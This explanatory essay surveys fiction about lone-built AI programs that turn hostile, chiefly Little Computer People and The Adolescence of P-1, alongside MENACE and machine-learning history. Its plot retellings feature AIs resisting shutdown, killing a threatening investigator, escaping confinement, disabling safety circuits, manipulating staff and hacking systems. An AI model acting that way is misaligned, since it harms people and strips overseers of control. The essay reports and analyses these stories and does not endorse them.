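# Fiction about home-built AI programs that turn hostile and learn how the physical world works

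## What kind of story is this, and what happens in Little Computer People?

*Little Computer People* is a comic science-fiction novel by Galen Surlak-Ramsey, published by Tiny Fox Press in February 2017. Its hero, Gabe Erikson, writes the world's first sentient program, loves it as a daughter, and then learns that it has decided to erase him. The novel is one of many stories about runaway AI, meaning AI that acts against its makers' wishes and that they can no longer readily stop or correct. In many of the famous ones, the AI belongs to an army, a company or a space mission. Gabe's program is home-built, meaning that one man made it outside any large institution, in this case on servers in his own house.

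The publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's page for *Little Computer People* (2017) compares the program, Pi, to HAL, GLaDOS and SHODAN, three rogue machines from film and video games. According to the synopsis, Pi is "mostly harmless" only because she does not yet fully understand the physical world, but she is learning.

### How Pi turns on her maker

At the start, Gabe's house is empty because his ex-girlfriend Michelle has moved out and taken the furniture, but he is content with a computer and racks of servers (Kirkus Reviews, 2016). On the servers he has created Little Computer People, a peaceful rural world where a digital being called Pi lives. It shares its name with David Crane's 1985 game for Activision, which the web directory Curlie lists as a forerunner of *The Sims*. Zzap's review of the game retold its premise, in which a lone programmer discovers a small person living inside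 his computer and furnishes a house to coax him out. The game's little people are friendly as long as the player feeds them.

Gabe is interested in Pi partly because he hopes to sell the system to an engineering firm, Pratt & Taiki, and become enormously rich. Before the sale, he falls for Kimiko, the adopted daughter of Michael Pratt, who wants proof that he is serious about dating her and insists that he go skydiving. All this distracts Gabe while Pi is growing more difficult.

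The trouble begins with an argument about whether Gabe exists as he claims to. Pi knows only the binary world of data inside the machine, and she challenges him to convince her that he isn't a program so tiny that he takes up no space. The challenge is fair given her evidence, because everything else she has dealt with is software and, although his words reach her, she can find nothing of his supposed size around her. Gabe replies that he exists outside her reality. Pi answers "I see" and then accuses him of lying. One reader on The StoryGraph, a book-tracking and review site, reported that Gabe repeatedly tries and fails to explain the outside world, and took this as a suggestion of why a god might not talk to his creation.

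Next Pi starts deleting data for fun, and Gabe has to cut the power. He admits to himself that he can't show the product to Pratt & Taiki yet. Then he removes a worm (a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another) from his system. This is routine maintenance for a programmer, but Pi calls him a murderer.

In the publisher's description of Surlak-Ramsey's *Little Computer People* (2017), "bad luck and bad logic" lead her to conclude that Gabe is a hostile program, and she decides to erase him. The steps in between are easy enough to supply:

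- Whatever acts is a program.
- Gabe acts, so Gabe is a program.
- He has destroyed another program, and he has cut the power to the machine on which Pi runs.
- A program that does such things is hostile, and the thing to do with a hostile program is to remove it.

Pi's argument goes wrong mainly because its opening premise is false, though nothing in Pi's experience contradicts it. Gabe took the argument's final step himself when he judged the worm hostile and deleted it, and Pi proposes to treat him the same way.

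She then hacks her way across the Web to find out where he is, and breaks into parts of his real life, including his bank account. At some point she starts a fire. According to the synopsis on the Blackwell's page, the next one will take more than Gabe's empty house. By the time he understands what she is doing and unplugs her modem, she has attracted the FBI's attention.

The FBI's interest gives Gabe a chance to stay out of prison and collect a great deal of money by handing Pi to the federal authorities. According to another StoryGraph reader, the people around him tell him to "kill" her. He refuses to give her up because he is convinced that the sweet program he wrote is still there under a mountain of rotten code, and he will risk everything to bring her back. It is less clear how far he could stop her. The publisher's description for advance readers says he won't surrender his daughter,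 but the synopsis on the Blackwell's page says he must quickly find a way to rein her in or shut her down, which suggests he no longer has one.

The publisher has also assigned blame in two ways, to a "colossal error" by Gabe in one account and to Pi's luck and reasoning in the other. Gabe's own diagnosis, rotten code, comes closer to treating Pi's hostility as an illness. The three explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies, since someone could argue Pi out of a bad inference but would have to repair bad code. Kimiko, whom Kirkus Reviews considers a down-to-earth foil for Gabe, rejects any account that leaves out the maker, telling him, "A true master accepts all responsibility, both the good and the bad."

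### What Pi has and what she lacks

Pi is a self-learning program, which means she changes her own behaviour from experience instead of following only the rules Gabe wrote. The plot depends on this, because she attacks Gabe as a result of conclusions she drew after he had finished writing her code. He never programmed her to attack him, and reading his original code would not have revealed that she would. In the review *Little Computer People by Galen Surlak-Ramsey*, Rose counted watching Pi change as she learns among the book's main pleasures.

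The publisher calls Pi "sentient". Strictly, a sentient being can feel or have experiences, whereas intelligence is the ability to work things out and reach goals. Science fiction rarely separates the two, and many stories use "sentient" loosely to mean "self-aware" or "intelligent". According to the SF Encyclopedia, a reference work on the genre, most writers would agree that a machine has to be self-aware to count as an AI. The encyclopedia also describes early stories in which a machine has a mind simply because its engineering is complete. In A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Ā* (1945), for instance, a machine that does little more than assess job applicants and assign careers turns out to have intelligence and a will of its own.

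Pi's hostile acts require intelligence but not sentience. A program that felt nothing could still misclassify Gabe, get into his bank account and search for his address. Her sentience matters to how readers judge Gabe's refusal to shut her down for good. If she can feel, shutting her down would be something like killing a child and his refusal is more than stubbornness, but otherwise he is risking prison for faulty software.

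Pi most obviously lacks common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts that people rarely state, such as that fire spreads and that people can be hurt. Gabe would hardly think to tell her that he has a body, or that a body takes up a different kind of space from a file. She also has a problem with grounding, the link between a system's words or symbols and the things in the world they stand for. She can talk with Gabe about an "outside", but for her the word is linked only to other data.

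Mary Shelley gave a careful picture of grounding two centuries earlier, in *Frankenstein* (1818). In Project Gutenberg's text of the novel, the creature finds a fire that some beggars have left in a forest. He enjoys the warmth, thrusts his hand into the embers, and pulls it out with a cry, wondering that one cause can have such opposite effects. He sees that the fire consists of wood and gathers branches, but they are wet and will not burn. He watches the wood nearest the heat dry out and catch fire, and works out that he must dry his fuel. Later he learns that a breeze revives the embers, and he makes a fan out of branches. He also tries cooking, which ruins berries but improves nuts and roots.

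The creature learns words only afterwards. Hiding in a hovel beside a cottage, he listens to the family for several months and learns the names of the most familiar things, "fire, milk, bread, and wood". He can pick out "good", "dearest" and "unhappy" as sounds but can't yet understand or apply them, presumably because no object in the room matches them. He has burnt his hand before he hears the word "fire", whereas Pi starts out knowing the language but has no experience of what it describes.

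Two more terms describe what Gabe can do about Pi. Confinement means keeping a running program cut off from the networks and machines through which it could act. An off switch is any means of stopping a system entirely, from a power cable to a shutdown command. Gabe uses his off switch early, over some deleted data, and evidently turns Pi on again. He resorts to confinement late, when he pulls out the modem, but by then she has already gone through it.

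A machine might also prevent people from using its off switch, as happens in Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954). Engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one and ask it whether there is a God. In the ending, which Calum Chace reprints in *favourite relevant sf short story*, the machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God." One of the engineers leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Brown's machine has what can be called a survival drive, a tendency to avoid being stopped or erased, whether programmed, learned, or adopted as a means to some other goal. It also has complete command of the physical world from the moment it is switched on, without any learning, which puts it at the opposite extreme from Pi.

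### Ability, motive and understanding

A program's danger involves at least three things: being able to do harm, wanting to do it, and understanding it. Stories of this sort tend to show them all increasing at once, but Pi does not develop them together. She does harm when she deletes data, but the only motive Kirkus Reviews reports is fun. After the affair of the worm, she wants Gabe gone but thinks he is software, so she may have little idea of what harming a man would involve, though a fire in his house would kill him whether or not she knew that people burn.

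The worm can spread through computers, but it doesn't want or understand anything. Shelley's creature has a good practical understanding of fire by the end of his first winter, but he has no wish to hurt anybody, and he spends his nights secretly gathering firewood for the family next door. He starts wanting to do harm later, after people have rejected him.

The distinction matters to the publisher's warning that Pi is learning. If she stays hostile, knowing more about the physical world makes her more dangerous. But her hostility rests on a mistake about what Gabe is. If she had understood bodies and houses before she judged him, she might have had no case against him. It is also possible that learning about them later would end her hostility, even while giving her more ways to act on it. The synopsis leaves that possibility out, perhaps because it would make the book sound less exciting.

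In this kind of story, one person or a small group makes a program that learns, becomes hostile to people, and gains knowledge of the physical world while it is hostile. Many well-known stories have only some of these features. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a computer rapidly becomes self-aware and prefers its Soviet counterpart to humanity, but it is the defence computer of the United States. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer becomes self-aware after repeated upgrades to handle additional tasks, so nobody set out to make a mind.

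Melanie Moyer's *The Original Glitch*, a novel about two AIs from a secretive laboratory, is a closer match. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, their creator's suicide leaves one isolated graduate student, Adler, in charge, and he struggles to contain the impulsive, imprisoned older AI while the laboratory shuts down around him. Adler is as alone with his problem as Gabe is, but a corporation paid for the laboratory, and the AI is already confined when he takes over.

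### Older versions of the plot

Much of Gabe's situation is already in *Frankenstein*. Victor Frankenstein works for nearly two years in a solitary chamber at the top of a house, neglecting his family and friends. He imagines himself as a father whose children will owe him more gratitude than any father has ever deserved. When the creature opens its eyes, he runs out of the room. Aberystwyth University's teaching page on the novel stresses that the creature turns malignant only because its irresponsible maker has spurned it. Gabe shares Victor's isolation and sense of fatherhood, but while Victor abandons a creature that means no harm, Gabe clings to a program that is trying to destroy him.

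A century after Shelley, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) replaced the single creature with a workforce of artificial labourers, made in Rossum's factory, who rise against humanity. The plot soon became standard. Isaac Asimov complained in the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), in a passage that the University of Michigan reproduces, that under the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum the genre had only one plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He had named the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex" in his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* entry quotes the sentence, in which a character concedes that the fear has a certain justification and that this is why the First Law exists. That law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, is a limit on behaviour that the makers build into the machine. Asimov thought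 such limits no stranger than the hilt on a knife or the safety valve on a pressure cooker. SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* entry calls his portrayal of himself as the pioneer who broke with the stock plot "a trifle disingenuous", because Eando Binder and others had written sympathetic robots before him. The roboticist Robin Murphy retells Binder's version in Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022): the robot Adam Link, in jail, finds a copy of Shelley's novel and at last understands why everyone treats him so badly. Writers kept using the old plot after Asimov introduced his built-in limits, as Brown did in "Answer", published seven years after "Little Lost Robot".

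### Reception

Critics and readers mostly enjoyed the comedy of *Little Computer People* but disagreed about its hero. Kirkus Reviews called it a "clever computer romp" that would entertain people who don't know bits from bytes, and found Gabe believable as a control freak obsessed with his own divinity. Rose was delighted with the book, liked the geeky characters and Gabe's computer-illiterate sister, and thought that Gabe grew over the course of the story. Several readers on The StoryGraph praised the programming jokes, the binary chapter numbers and the lines of C++ code before each chapter. Many of these readers had received free copies through giveaways or from the publisher, so their praise is weak evidence of what paying readers thought of the book.

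The complaints carry more weight for the same reason, and they are consistent. Kirkus Reviews objected that Surlak-Ramsey too often reduces Kimiko, an otherwise excellent character, to a "samurai hottie" and a Dream Girl. A StoryGraph reader cited the same phrase and the repeated mentions of her "almond eyes" as objectifying and racially problematic, and found it unbelievable that Kimiko puts up with Gabe's behaviour. Another wrote that the book was not for her, as a woman. She cited a friend of Gabe's who says women can't be trusted because they only want babies, and she thought the love story added nothing. A third reader found the romance forced and the hero conceited, and thought the book wasted a good idea, an AI as a rebellious teenage daughter.

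The woman who felt shut out also could not tell whether Surlak-Ramsey meant Gabe to be obnoxious or shared his outlook. The answer affects how to read the whole novel. If Gabe is meant to be obnoxious, then the way he looks at Kimiko is meant as a flaw, like his god complex, and Pi's revolt is partly a judgement on him. If not, the book is a simpler comedy about a clever man with a difficult program. Reviewers who saw Gabe humbled by Pi lean towards the first, more generous reading, though the many remarks about Kimiko's looks count against it.

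Readers argued less about the story's technical side. The same reader found its details believable and thought that, given where the technology is heading, somebody might plausibly build an AI that turns manic. Another was glad that the novel explored large questions about AI through what one such program would do to the few people near it, rather than through the fate of the world.

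## How does a program written by one person become powerful in these novels?

One programmer can't write, line by line, a mind that outwits armies and governments, so novelists who start with a lone programmer have to find another source for most of the program's power. Sometimes the program learns, as Gabe's Pi does, and sometimes it uses a network of computers that other people built and paid for. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student's program does both and takes over almost every large computer in the United States. The student gets the idea from a real learning machine made of matchboxes.

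### *The Adolescence of P-1*

In 1974 Gregory Burgess is an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, drifting through liberal arts courses with grades just good enough to stay enrolled. Then his friends show him the university's IBM System/360, a mainframe (a large computer shared by many users). He changes his major to computer science and becomes obsessed with taking over the machine by getting his own program to run as the supervisor, the program that controls all the others. When a friend tells him about a magazine article on teaching matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe, Gregory gets the idea that a program could learn to break into computers by trying, failing and remembering.

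He sets aside part of the mainframe's memory for experiments and labels it P-1, a name cryptic enough for the operators to overlook. The program he develops there follows communication links to other computers and tries to take them over. It records its failed attempts and uses them to adjust later ones. Whenever it succeeds, it copies itself and everything it has learned to the new machine. After the university catches and expels him, he continues the work on rented commercial computers.

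The main goal of the version that finally works is to acquire as much storage as it can without disturbing the host computer's normal work. Its other goal is to avoid detection, and Gregory means it to delete itself entirely if the host's work requires that. One part of the program figures out what any piece of code does. Another part writes new code for whatever function the program needs, an ability Ryan presents as the necessary ingredient of creativity.

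Gregory starts the program on 14 September 1974, and two days later it controls 114 computers. At that rate, doubling about every seven hours, it would have controlled 20,000 within five days. Uneasy, he sends a "killer" program after it. The killer fails, but because the original program has stopped answering him, Gregory assumes that it is dead and the experiment is over.

The program keeps growing, though far more slowly than in its first two days, and by the end of 1976 it controls 7,700 machines. It learns how telephone exchanges work and starts a history file so that it can base decisions on earlier ones. It also learns that power failures and people can harm it. It discovers Pi-Delta, a top-secret government installation that can keep itself running for long periods, and decides that it must get in to survive in the long term. Security there is too tight, and the attempt alerts military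 investigators. P-1, as the program now calls itself, concludes that it needs a human helper.

In 1977 Gregory is working for an American programming firm when his boss calls him to the operator's terminal, where somebody is asking for him. He takes it for a prank from a remote site. Then he types his old status command, and the reply lists 20,195 computers with about 5,800 megabytes of memory in total. P-1 now speaks fluent English. It explains that looking for storage and avoiding detection were enough like hunger and fear to start a mind, and that it became self-aware once it had enough room. It gives Gregory money to develop Crysto, an experimental four-gigabyte memory unit large enough to hold all of P-1. Gregory and Linda, now his wife, set up a company and recruit Crysto's inventor, Dr Hundley.

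A Navy investigator named Burke works out that the intruder at Pi-Delta was a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of prison, Gregory and Hundley go to Pi-Delta and persuade P-1 to act as the installation's security monitor. P-1 compiles a personality profile of everyone it deals with and decides from Burke's profile that he is dangerous. It alters a flight controller's screen, which leads the controller to give the wrong instructions, and Burke's plane flies into the ground.

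The military now considers P-1 unstable and attacks the building. P-1 tries to escape over microwave links, but the soldiers destroy the antennas. It holds them off with explosives it planted in case of an assault, then agrees to let them in so that fewer people die. They begin laying charges in the computer room and kill Gregory when he tries to stop them. P-1 sets off the rest of its explosives and destroys everything. Months later, Linda goes back to the computer lab at Waterloo and sadly types "p 1" on a terminal. As she turns to leave, the terminal prints "OOLCAY ITAY", Pig Latin for "cool it".

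P-1's drive to survive comes fairly directly from how Gregory programmed it. He wrote it to keep getting better at evading people who might remove it, and he seems not to have considered that he might one day be one of them. P-1 has no general grudge against humanity. It kills Burke because he threatens it, and blows up the building after the soldiers kill the one person it had sought out.

Spreading to other machines also makes the program hard to kill. The essayist Menick argues that stories about sentient computers, like gothic ghost stories, are about entrapment and escape. His example is Robert Harris's *The Fear Index* (2011), in which a physicist takes an axe to the hardware running his trading program after the software has already moved to other servers.

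### The matchbox machine

The magazine article was Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, *How to build a game-learning machine* (1962). Gardner described a device by Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh who had helped break German codes during the war. Michie had no computer readily available, so he built the device from matchboxes and coloured beads. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine.

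MENACE always plays first. Michie (1963) explained in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* that the first player can face 287 different positions, if rotations and reflections of a board count as the same position. Each position has its own box, with the board drawn on the front and coloured beads inside. Each colour stands for a square where the machine could play. Later accounts usually give 304 boxes.

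To find MENACE's move, a person takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition at the front catches one bead, whose colour indicates the move. The person then plays the opponent's move, finds the box for the new position, and repeats this until the game ends.

All the learning happens after the game, when the operator goes back to the boxes that MENACE used. If MENACE lost, the operator keeps the bead taken from each box. If it tied, the operator puts each bead back with one extra of the same colour, and if it won, with three extra.

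On an empty board only three opening moves are really different: a corner, the middle of a side, and the centre. The first box holds four beads for each, 12 in all. Suppose MENACE opens in a corner. Its chance of opening there again depends on how the game turns out:

| Result | Corner beads | All beads in the box | Chance of a corner next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 | 12 | 33% |
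| Win | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| Draw | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| Loss | 3 | 11 | 27% |

A move with *n* beads out of *N* has a chance of *n*/*N*, and after the game this becomes (*n* + *k*)/(*N* + *k*), where *k* is 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Michie put fewer beads in the boxes for later moves, because a late move is more likely to have decided the game. The same reward therefore changes MENACE's late moves faster than its opening. By its fourth turn, three squares are empty and each has one bead. Each move also starts at 33%, but one win gives it four of six beads, or 67%, and one loss removes it for good.

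In its first tournament, MENACE played 220 games against Michie over 16 hours, and after about 20 games it was drawing consistently. Michie later had the method programmed on a Ferranti Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second. This version multiplied the odds of a move instead of counting beads. If the multiplier for a win was 2, a move with odds of 2 to 3 (a 40% chance) went to 4 to 3 (57%). Earlier moves got weaker multipliers. When both sides were learning, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games.

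The computer learned less well against an opponent that moved at random, and it did not reach perfect play in either of two trial runs. Michie thought the rewards had been too strong, so the machine settled on certain moves too early and never fully unlearned them. The character who describes the matchboxes to Gregory is more optimistic, saying that once they start winning, they never lose.

### Where Ryan leaps ahead

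Any story about a lone programmer needs the program to surpass its author, and this kind of learning can make that happen. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He had supplied only the rules, a sense of direction, and a rough list of features that might matter, without saying how much each one counted. Gardner (1991), in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine*, pointed out that a chess program could play rapidly against itself and soon gain far more experience than any human player.

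Michie wrote that his method works only if the possible positions are few enough to list. Oliver Child, a student who built his own set of matchboxes and described it in Chalkdust's *Menace*, noted that Go has more possible layouts than there are atoms in the universe, so Go programs have to look for similar patterns instead of storing every position. Child also found that MENACE can learn bad habits from luck. When he trained it against a program that moved at random, that program often failed to block an obvious line, and MENACE was rewarded for moves that a competent player would have punished. Against a perfect opponent, MENACE lost so often that some boxes ran out of beads, including the one for the empty board, so it could no longer make a first move.

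P-1's early career is the more believable part of the novel because breaking into a computer, like playing a game, has a clear result. The program either gets in or doesn't, and can adjust accordingly. But a list of past attempts is little help with a kind of computer the program has never met. Ryan has P-1 handle these with a part that writes new code on demand, and he doesn't explain how it works. It also isn't obvious how one student produced so much software. Donald Byrd, who worked in academic computing at Indiana University, estimated that the four reels of tape in the story would hold about 800,000 lines. At a hundred lines a day, with no days off, Gregory would have needed almost 22 years to write them.

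Ryan then has P-1 go from breaking into computers to holding conversations, which is a much larger leap. Nobody scores a sentence as a win or a loss, so P-1 has no equivalent of the beads for learning when it has understood a newspaper. The hunger and fear that P-1 describes to Gregory might give it a reason to learn English, but they don't explain how it could.

### Byrd's criticism, then and now

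Byrd made this objection at length in the September 1981 issue of *BYTE*, a computer magazine. He compared P-1 with the computer in James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979). In Hogan's novel, a team of experts gives the computer increasingly hard problems. Even with their help, it ends up with a limited knowledge of the world and apparently no English. P-1 has no teacher after it escapes, yet it comes back sounding like a well-educated adult. Byrd thought the outcome in Hogan's novel was about right and P-1's was wildly improbable.

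According to Ryan, P-1 has read all of Shakespeare and reads three newspapers a day. Byrd replied that it could look up every word in a dictionary and still understand nothing, as the makers of early translation programs had discovered. If it could reach the level of a third-grader, it might use children's books to work its way up, but he didn't believe it could get that far even with a teacher. He guessed that P-1's machines together had about 250 times the power of the fastest computer of the time, but he didn't think this would help, because brute force was a poor way to get intelligence. For example, a computer would have to examine about 10¹²⁰ possibilities to play perfect chess by checking every line, and having 250 times the power would make no difference to a task that large.

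Byrd also complained more broadly that Ryan and others misunderstood intelligence itself, which he considered a worse fault than misunderstanding computers. He was even harsher about David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), in which a psychologist, David Auberson, has to guide an artificial mind called HARLIE from childhood to adulthood. HARLIE isn't home-built, and he turns against some of the people around him because they want to switch him off. Gerrold attributes HARLIE's intelligence to special hardware called "judgment circuits", and Byrd found the idea that anyone could package judgment so neatly ridiculous.

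Byrd thought that judgment and creativity come from the way a whole system is organised, and he borrowed an example from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Two programmers told Hofstadter that their shared computer became very slow with about 35 users. He joked that they should find where the number 35 was stored and change it to 60. The limit results from everything the machine does at once, so the number isn't stored anywhere. Byrd thought it was the same mistake to look for a judgment circuit, or for the part of P-1 that makes it creative. He did not object to writers leaving their machines unexplained, as Arthur C. Clarke and Stanley Kubrick mostly did with HAL.

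More than forty years later, Byrd's claim that a program couldn't learn English by reading has proved wrong. Language models, AI systems that train by predicting text, have learned fluent English mainly by reading, and nobody had to bring them up to third-grade level first. During training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what actually comes next, then slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make the right answer more likely. Michie's beads similarly made winning moves more likely. But text supplies a correct answer at every step instead of one result at the end of a game, and what the model learns from one sentence also changes how it handles others, since there is no separate box for each. P-1 has no training procedure like this, so Byrd was still right to doubt that Ryan had explained anything.

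He was also too dismissive of computing power. His chess calculation is correct, but it applies to a machine that examines every possibility, which language models don't do. They have improved greatly as developers used more computing power and more text. Byrd suggested that Ryan could have made the story fairly plausible by moving it to the 1990s, replacing the 360s with imaginary IBM 390s, and making Gregory a genius. IBM released a System/390 in 1990, but computers took about thirty more years to converse as well as P-1.

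P-1's memory of 5,800 megabytes, less than 0.3 megabytes for each of its 20,000 mainframes, is less absurd than it looks. Many companies now publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Several of these have about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model that size takes up 500,000 megabytes, 86 times as much as P-1 had. But a model with about 11 billion parameters, compressed the same way, would fit into P-1's memory. Models of that size hold a good conversation, and people run them on home computers.

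But P-1 would have been much too slow to train one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each piece of text, which comes to 6 × 10²³ calculations for ten billion parameters and ten trillion pieces of text. The fastest computer Byrd had in mind, the CYBER 205, could do roughly 400 million calculations a second, so 250 of them could do about 10¹¹. At that rate, training would have taken around 190,000 years. Byrd admitted that his factor of 250 might be ten times too high or too low, but even with ten times the computing power, P-1 would have needed about 19,000 years of training before it could talk to Gregory.

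Byrd's point about judgment has held up best. Language models acquired both grammar and judgment from the same training, and both are spread over the same enormous set of numbers, not split into components that developers wrote separately. The models can also write working code from a plain description, as the creative part of Gregory's program was supposed to do, and this ability too came from training on text and code, not from a special module. The lone programmer's position is therefore odder than Ryan imagined, because someone who trains a model can read the whole training program and still not know what the result will do, whereas Gregory could in principle have read and understood every line he wrote.

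### Accidents, breeding and permission

Other writers have avoided some of Ryan's difficulties by giving the program a better start. In *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946), nobody writes the dangerous program. A "logic" is a household machine with a screen and keys, which people use for telephone calls, news, sums and children's programmes. It is connected to the "tank", a building full of recorded facts that is linked to every other tank in the country. Joe comes off the assembly line with a flaw too small for precision gauges to detect, and it gives him a mind of his own. A family buys him and leaves him switched on when they go out for the afternoon.

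"Joe ain't vicious, you understand," says the narrator, a repairman. Joe only wants to work well, and he has noticed that logics can do many things nobody has asked of them. He rearranges the connections in the tank, turns off the circuits that block improper questions, and has every logic in town offer to answer anything. One man asks as a joke how to get rid of his wife and receives a recipe for an undetectable poison. A drunk learns how to sober up instantly and makes a fortune from it. A fourteen-year-old boy gets plans for an excellent counterfeiting machine. There are 54 more robberies than usual in 24 hours. Other people start asking how to impose their favourite social system, or what weapons would let Superior Men take over.

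Joe gets this power from a network that already runs the country. When the repairman begs the technicians to shut down the tank, one of them answers that it has handled every firm's computing for years, and that people have forgotten how to live without it. Yet Joe is easy to stop. When the father of the family switches him off for the night, the trouble ends everywhere at once, and it starts again when the children turn him back on in the morning. The repairman realises that only a logic could have arranged all this. He asks a coin-operated one where to find the machine responsible, and since logics can't lie, it gives him the address. He replaces Joe with an ordinary logic and hides Joe in his cellar. The repairman is sometimes tempted to turn Joe on again and ask how to get rich or stay young.

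Edward Lerner's *Fools' Experiments* (2008) uses breeding instead of an accident. Usually, a programmer breeds software by making many slightly different versions of a program, testing them, keeping the best, and making new variations from those. The programmer has to be able to recognise success but needn't know how to achieve it. In Zeringue's *Fools' Experiments* (2008), an entry in a blog series about page 69 of new books, Lerner explained that evolution happens quickly inside a computer, so people who breed software might get a revolution in a short time, or might lose control of it. He summed up the novel as a story in which humans are not alone and have themselves to blame.

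Alternative Worlds' review, *Fool's Experiments*, identifies the breeder as AJ Rosenberg, a computer scientist who makes a program that can modify itself and tells it to survive at all costs, so it starts with the survival drive that P-1 develops as a side effect. Publishers Weekly's *Fools' Experiments* says the program was originally meant to solve problems and that the military-industrial complex recklessly encouraged the work. The program evolves in confinement in a laboratory and then escapes onto the internet. SFWA's *Edward M. Lerner*, a writers' association's announcement of the paperback, lists mid-air plane collisions and opened floodgates among the results. Eventually the program takes control of the American nuclear missiles. Rosenberg didn't have to design anything so capable, because he set a task and the program evolved to meet it through selection. Survival was a terrible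 task to choose, though, because any version that people could easily delete would have failed it.

William Hertling wrote *Avogadro Corp* (2011) to answer a doubt that this kind of story has to address. Hertling recalls arguing over lunch that faster computers would inevitably lead to human-level AI. His friend objected that people would have to program it and weren't clever enough to create something as clever as themselves, and challenged him to describe how it could happen. In the scenario he came up with, David Ryan leads a team at the world's largest internet company that is developing ELOPe, a feature that rewrites emails to make them more persuasive. It works very well but needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, which David has hidden from the company's executives. One of them gives him two weeks to fix the problem.

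David can't fix it, so a few days before the deadline he stays up late and adds a hidden instruction to maximise the success of the project. He also has the software filter the company's email and quietly improve any message that mentions ELOPe. Soon ELOPe has thousands of new servers, and experts arrive to make its code faster. Later it begins manipulating people to remove threats, and sends David's chief architect on a pointless trip to Wisconsin just when David needs him. An old auditor who distrusts computers and keeps his records on paper is the first person to suspect anything from the accounts.

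A team wrote most of ELOPe, but one man wrote the dangerous part in one night. ELOPe needs much less intelligence than P-1 does because it can already persuade people by email, which is the skill it needs to get more computers, and David has told it whose interests to serve. Hertling leaves open whether ELOPe is an enemy, since by the end it seems to be promoting peace agreements and steadying the financial markets.

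Stanfill's *Carbon Zero* (2026) returns to a smaller scale, that of a summer project. Stanfill earned a doctorate in AI in 1983 and spent years designing software for parallel computers before writing novels. His heroine, Abigail, has a summer job at Intelligenics, where she has made Xerxes, a program that maintains computer networks. She taught it by taking it through five years of the support department's records. On the Fourth of July, she wants to impress her boss, Vanessa, by letting Xerxes control the devices in her apartment. The company's firewall blocks it from her home network, so she asks Xerxes whether it can think of a creative solution.

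Xerxes says that it can, and that the demonstration will be more exciting if it keeps the method secret. Abigail agrees. When Vanessa arrives, Xerxes tells her that it could reach the apartment from the cloud, where the company keeps a copy of its products for demonstrations. It would only need her permission to copy itself there. She hesitates, then types an authorisation code. Abigail opens a file that Xerxes emailed her, and a few minutes later a king in a purple robe appears on her television. Xerxes has found 35 devices in the apartment and taken control of the lights, the heating and the security system.

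At this point, Xerxes has not turned against anyone. It does what Abigail asked, breaks no rule, and kneels to her before it vanishes from the screen. Gregory's program had to learn from its failures how to get onto other people's computers, but Xerxes sends a request to a manager, who approves it because she is curious to see what will happen.

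## Why does it matter whether the program understands the physical world?

Galen Surlak-Ramsey and James P. Hogan give opposite answers to this question. In *Little Computer People*, Pi is mostly harmless while she doesn't understand the world outside Gabe's servers, so each thing she learns about it makes her more dangerous. In Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a computer network nearly kills people on the Moon while doing the job they gave it, because nobody has told it what people take for granted. Hogan's scientists conclude that they have to teach their machines more about the world, and the rest of the novel is about whether they will risk doing so.

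### *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*

Hogan was a systems-design engineer before he became a full-time writer, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Hogan, James P*. In this story, he is unusually careful about what a machine knows at each stage. His machines belong to governments and are built by large teams, so the program isn't home-built.

By the mid-twenty-first century, a computer network named TITAN handles much of the practical business of Earth and the Moon. Engineers have recently added HESPER, the Heuristic Self-Programming Extendable Routine, which lets the network learn and find its own ways of doing a job. As Daily Kos retells the opening, a survey crew on the Moon decides that the landscape needs to be reshaped for an engineering project, sends TITAN the survey data, and asks what it has available for the work.

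The crew expect HESPER to assign them some earth-moving machines. But HESPER finds that the Moon's mass driver, a launcher that throws mined material into space, would be quicker, and uses it to bombard the unwanted rock from a distance. This gets the job done but nearly kills the people nearby.

HESPER's plan required a good grasp of physics in the narrow sense of trajectories and impacts. But the network lacked the knowledge that a person who asks for a hill to be cleared also wants to survive, and the crew would never have thought to type that. Tani (2015), in *未来の二つの顔*, an appreciation of the novel's Japanese edition, picks out a comment by the hero, Raymond Dyer, the scientist who leads the HESPER research. Dyer points out that any problem is easy if there are no constraints on the solution, and that one reliable way to get rid of a cat's fleas is to put the cat in an incinerator.

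Dyer already has a project that might supply the missing constraints. FISE, short for functional integration using a simulated environment, is meant to teach a program common sense in an artificial world where mistakes do no harm. The Future of Things' *Don't Burn the Cat* describes the scene in which the program controls a simulated man named Hector, who has to fry an egg in a simplified house. The program can't look up the simulation's rules for how objects behave. It can only make Hector do something and observe the result.

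First Hector takes the egg out of the refrigerator too roughly and breaks it. The program detects the broken egg but doesn't know this is bad until the researchers tell it. Then Hector puts the butter in the pan with its wrapper on, and they have to explain that the wrapper comes off first. Finally he puts an egg in the pan still in its shell, because they told him not to break it.

Each correction was true, and the last mistake follows from the first one. The researchers could add a rule that eggs should be broken over the pan and not on the way to it, but they would then need another rule for the shell and more for every other food. A general rule about removing the outside of food before cooking it works for butter but fails for many vegetables. The Future of Things observes that a child learning to cook makes different mistakes from these.

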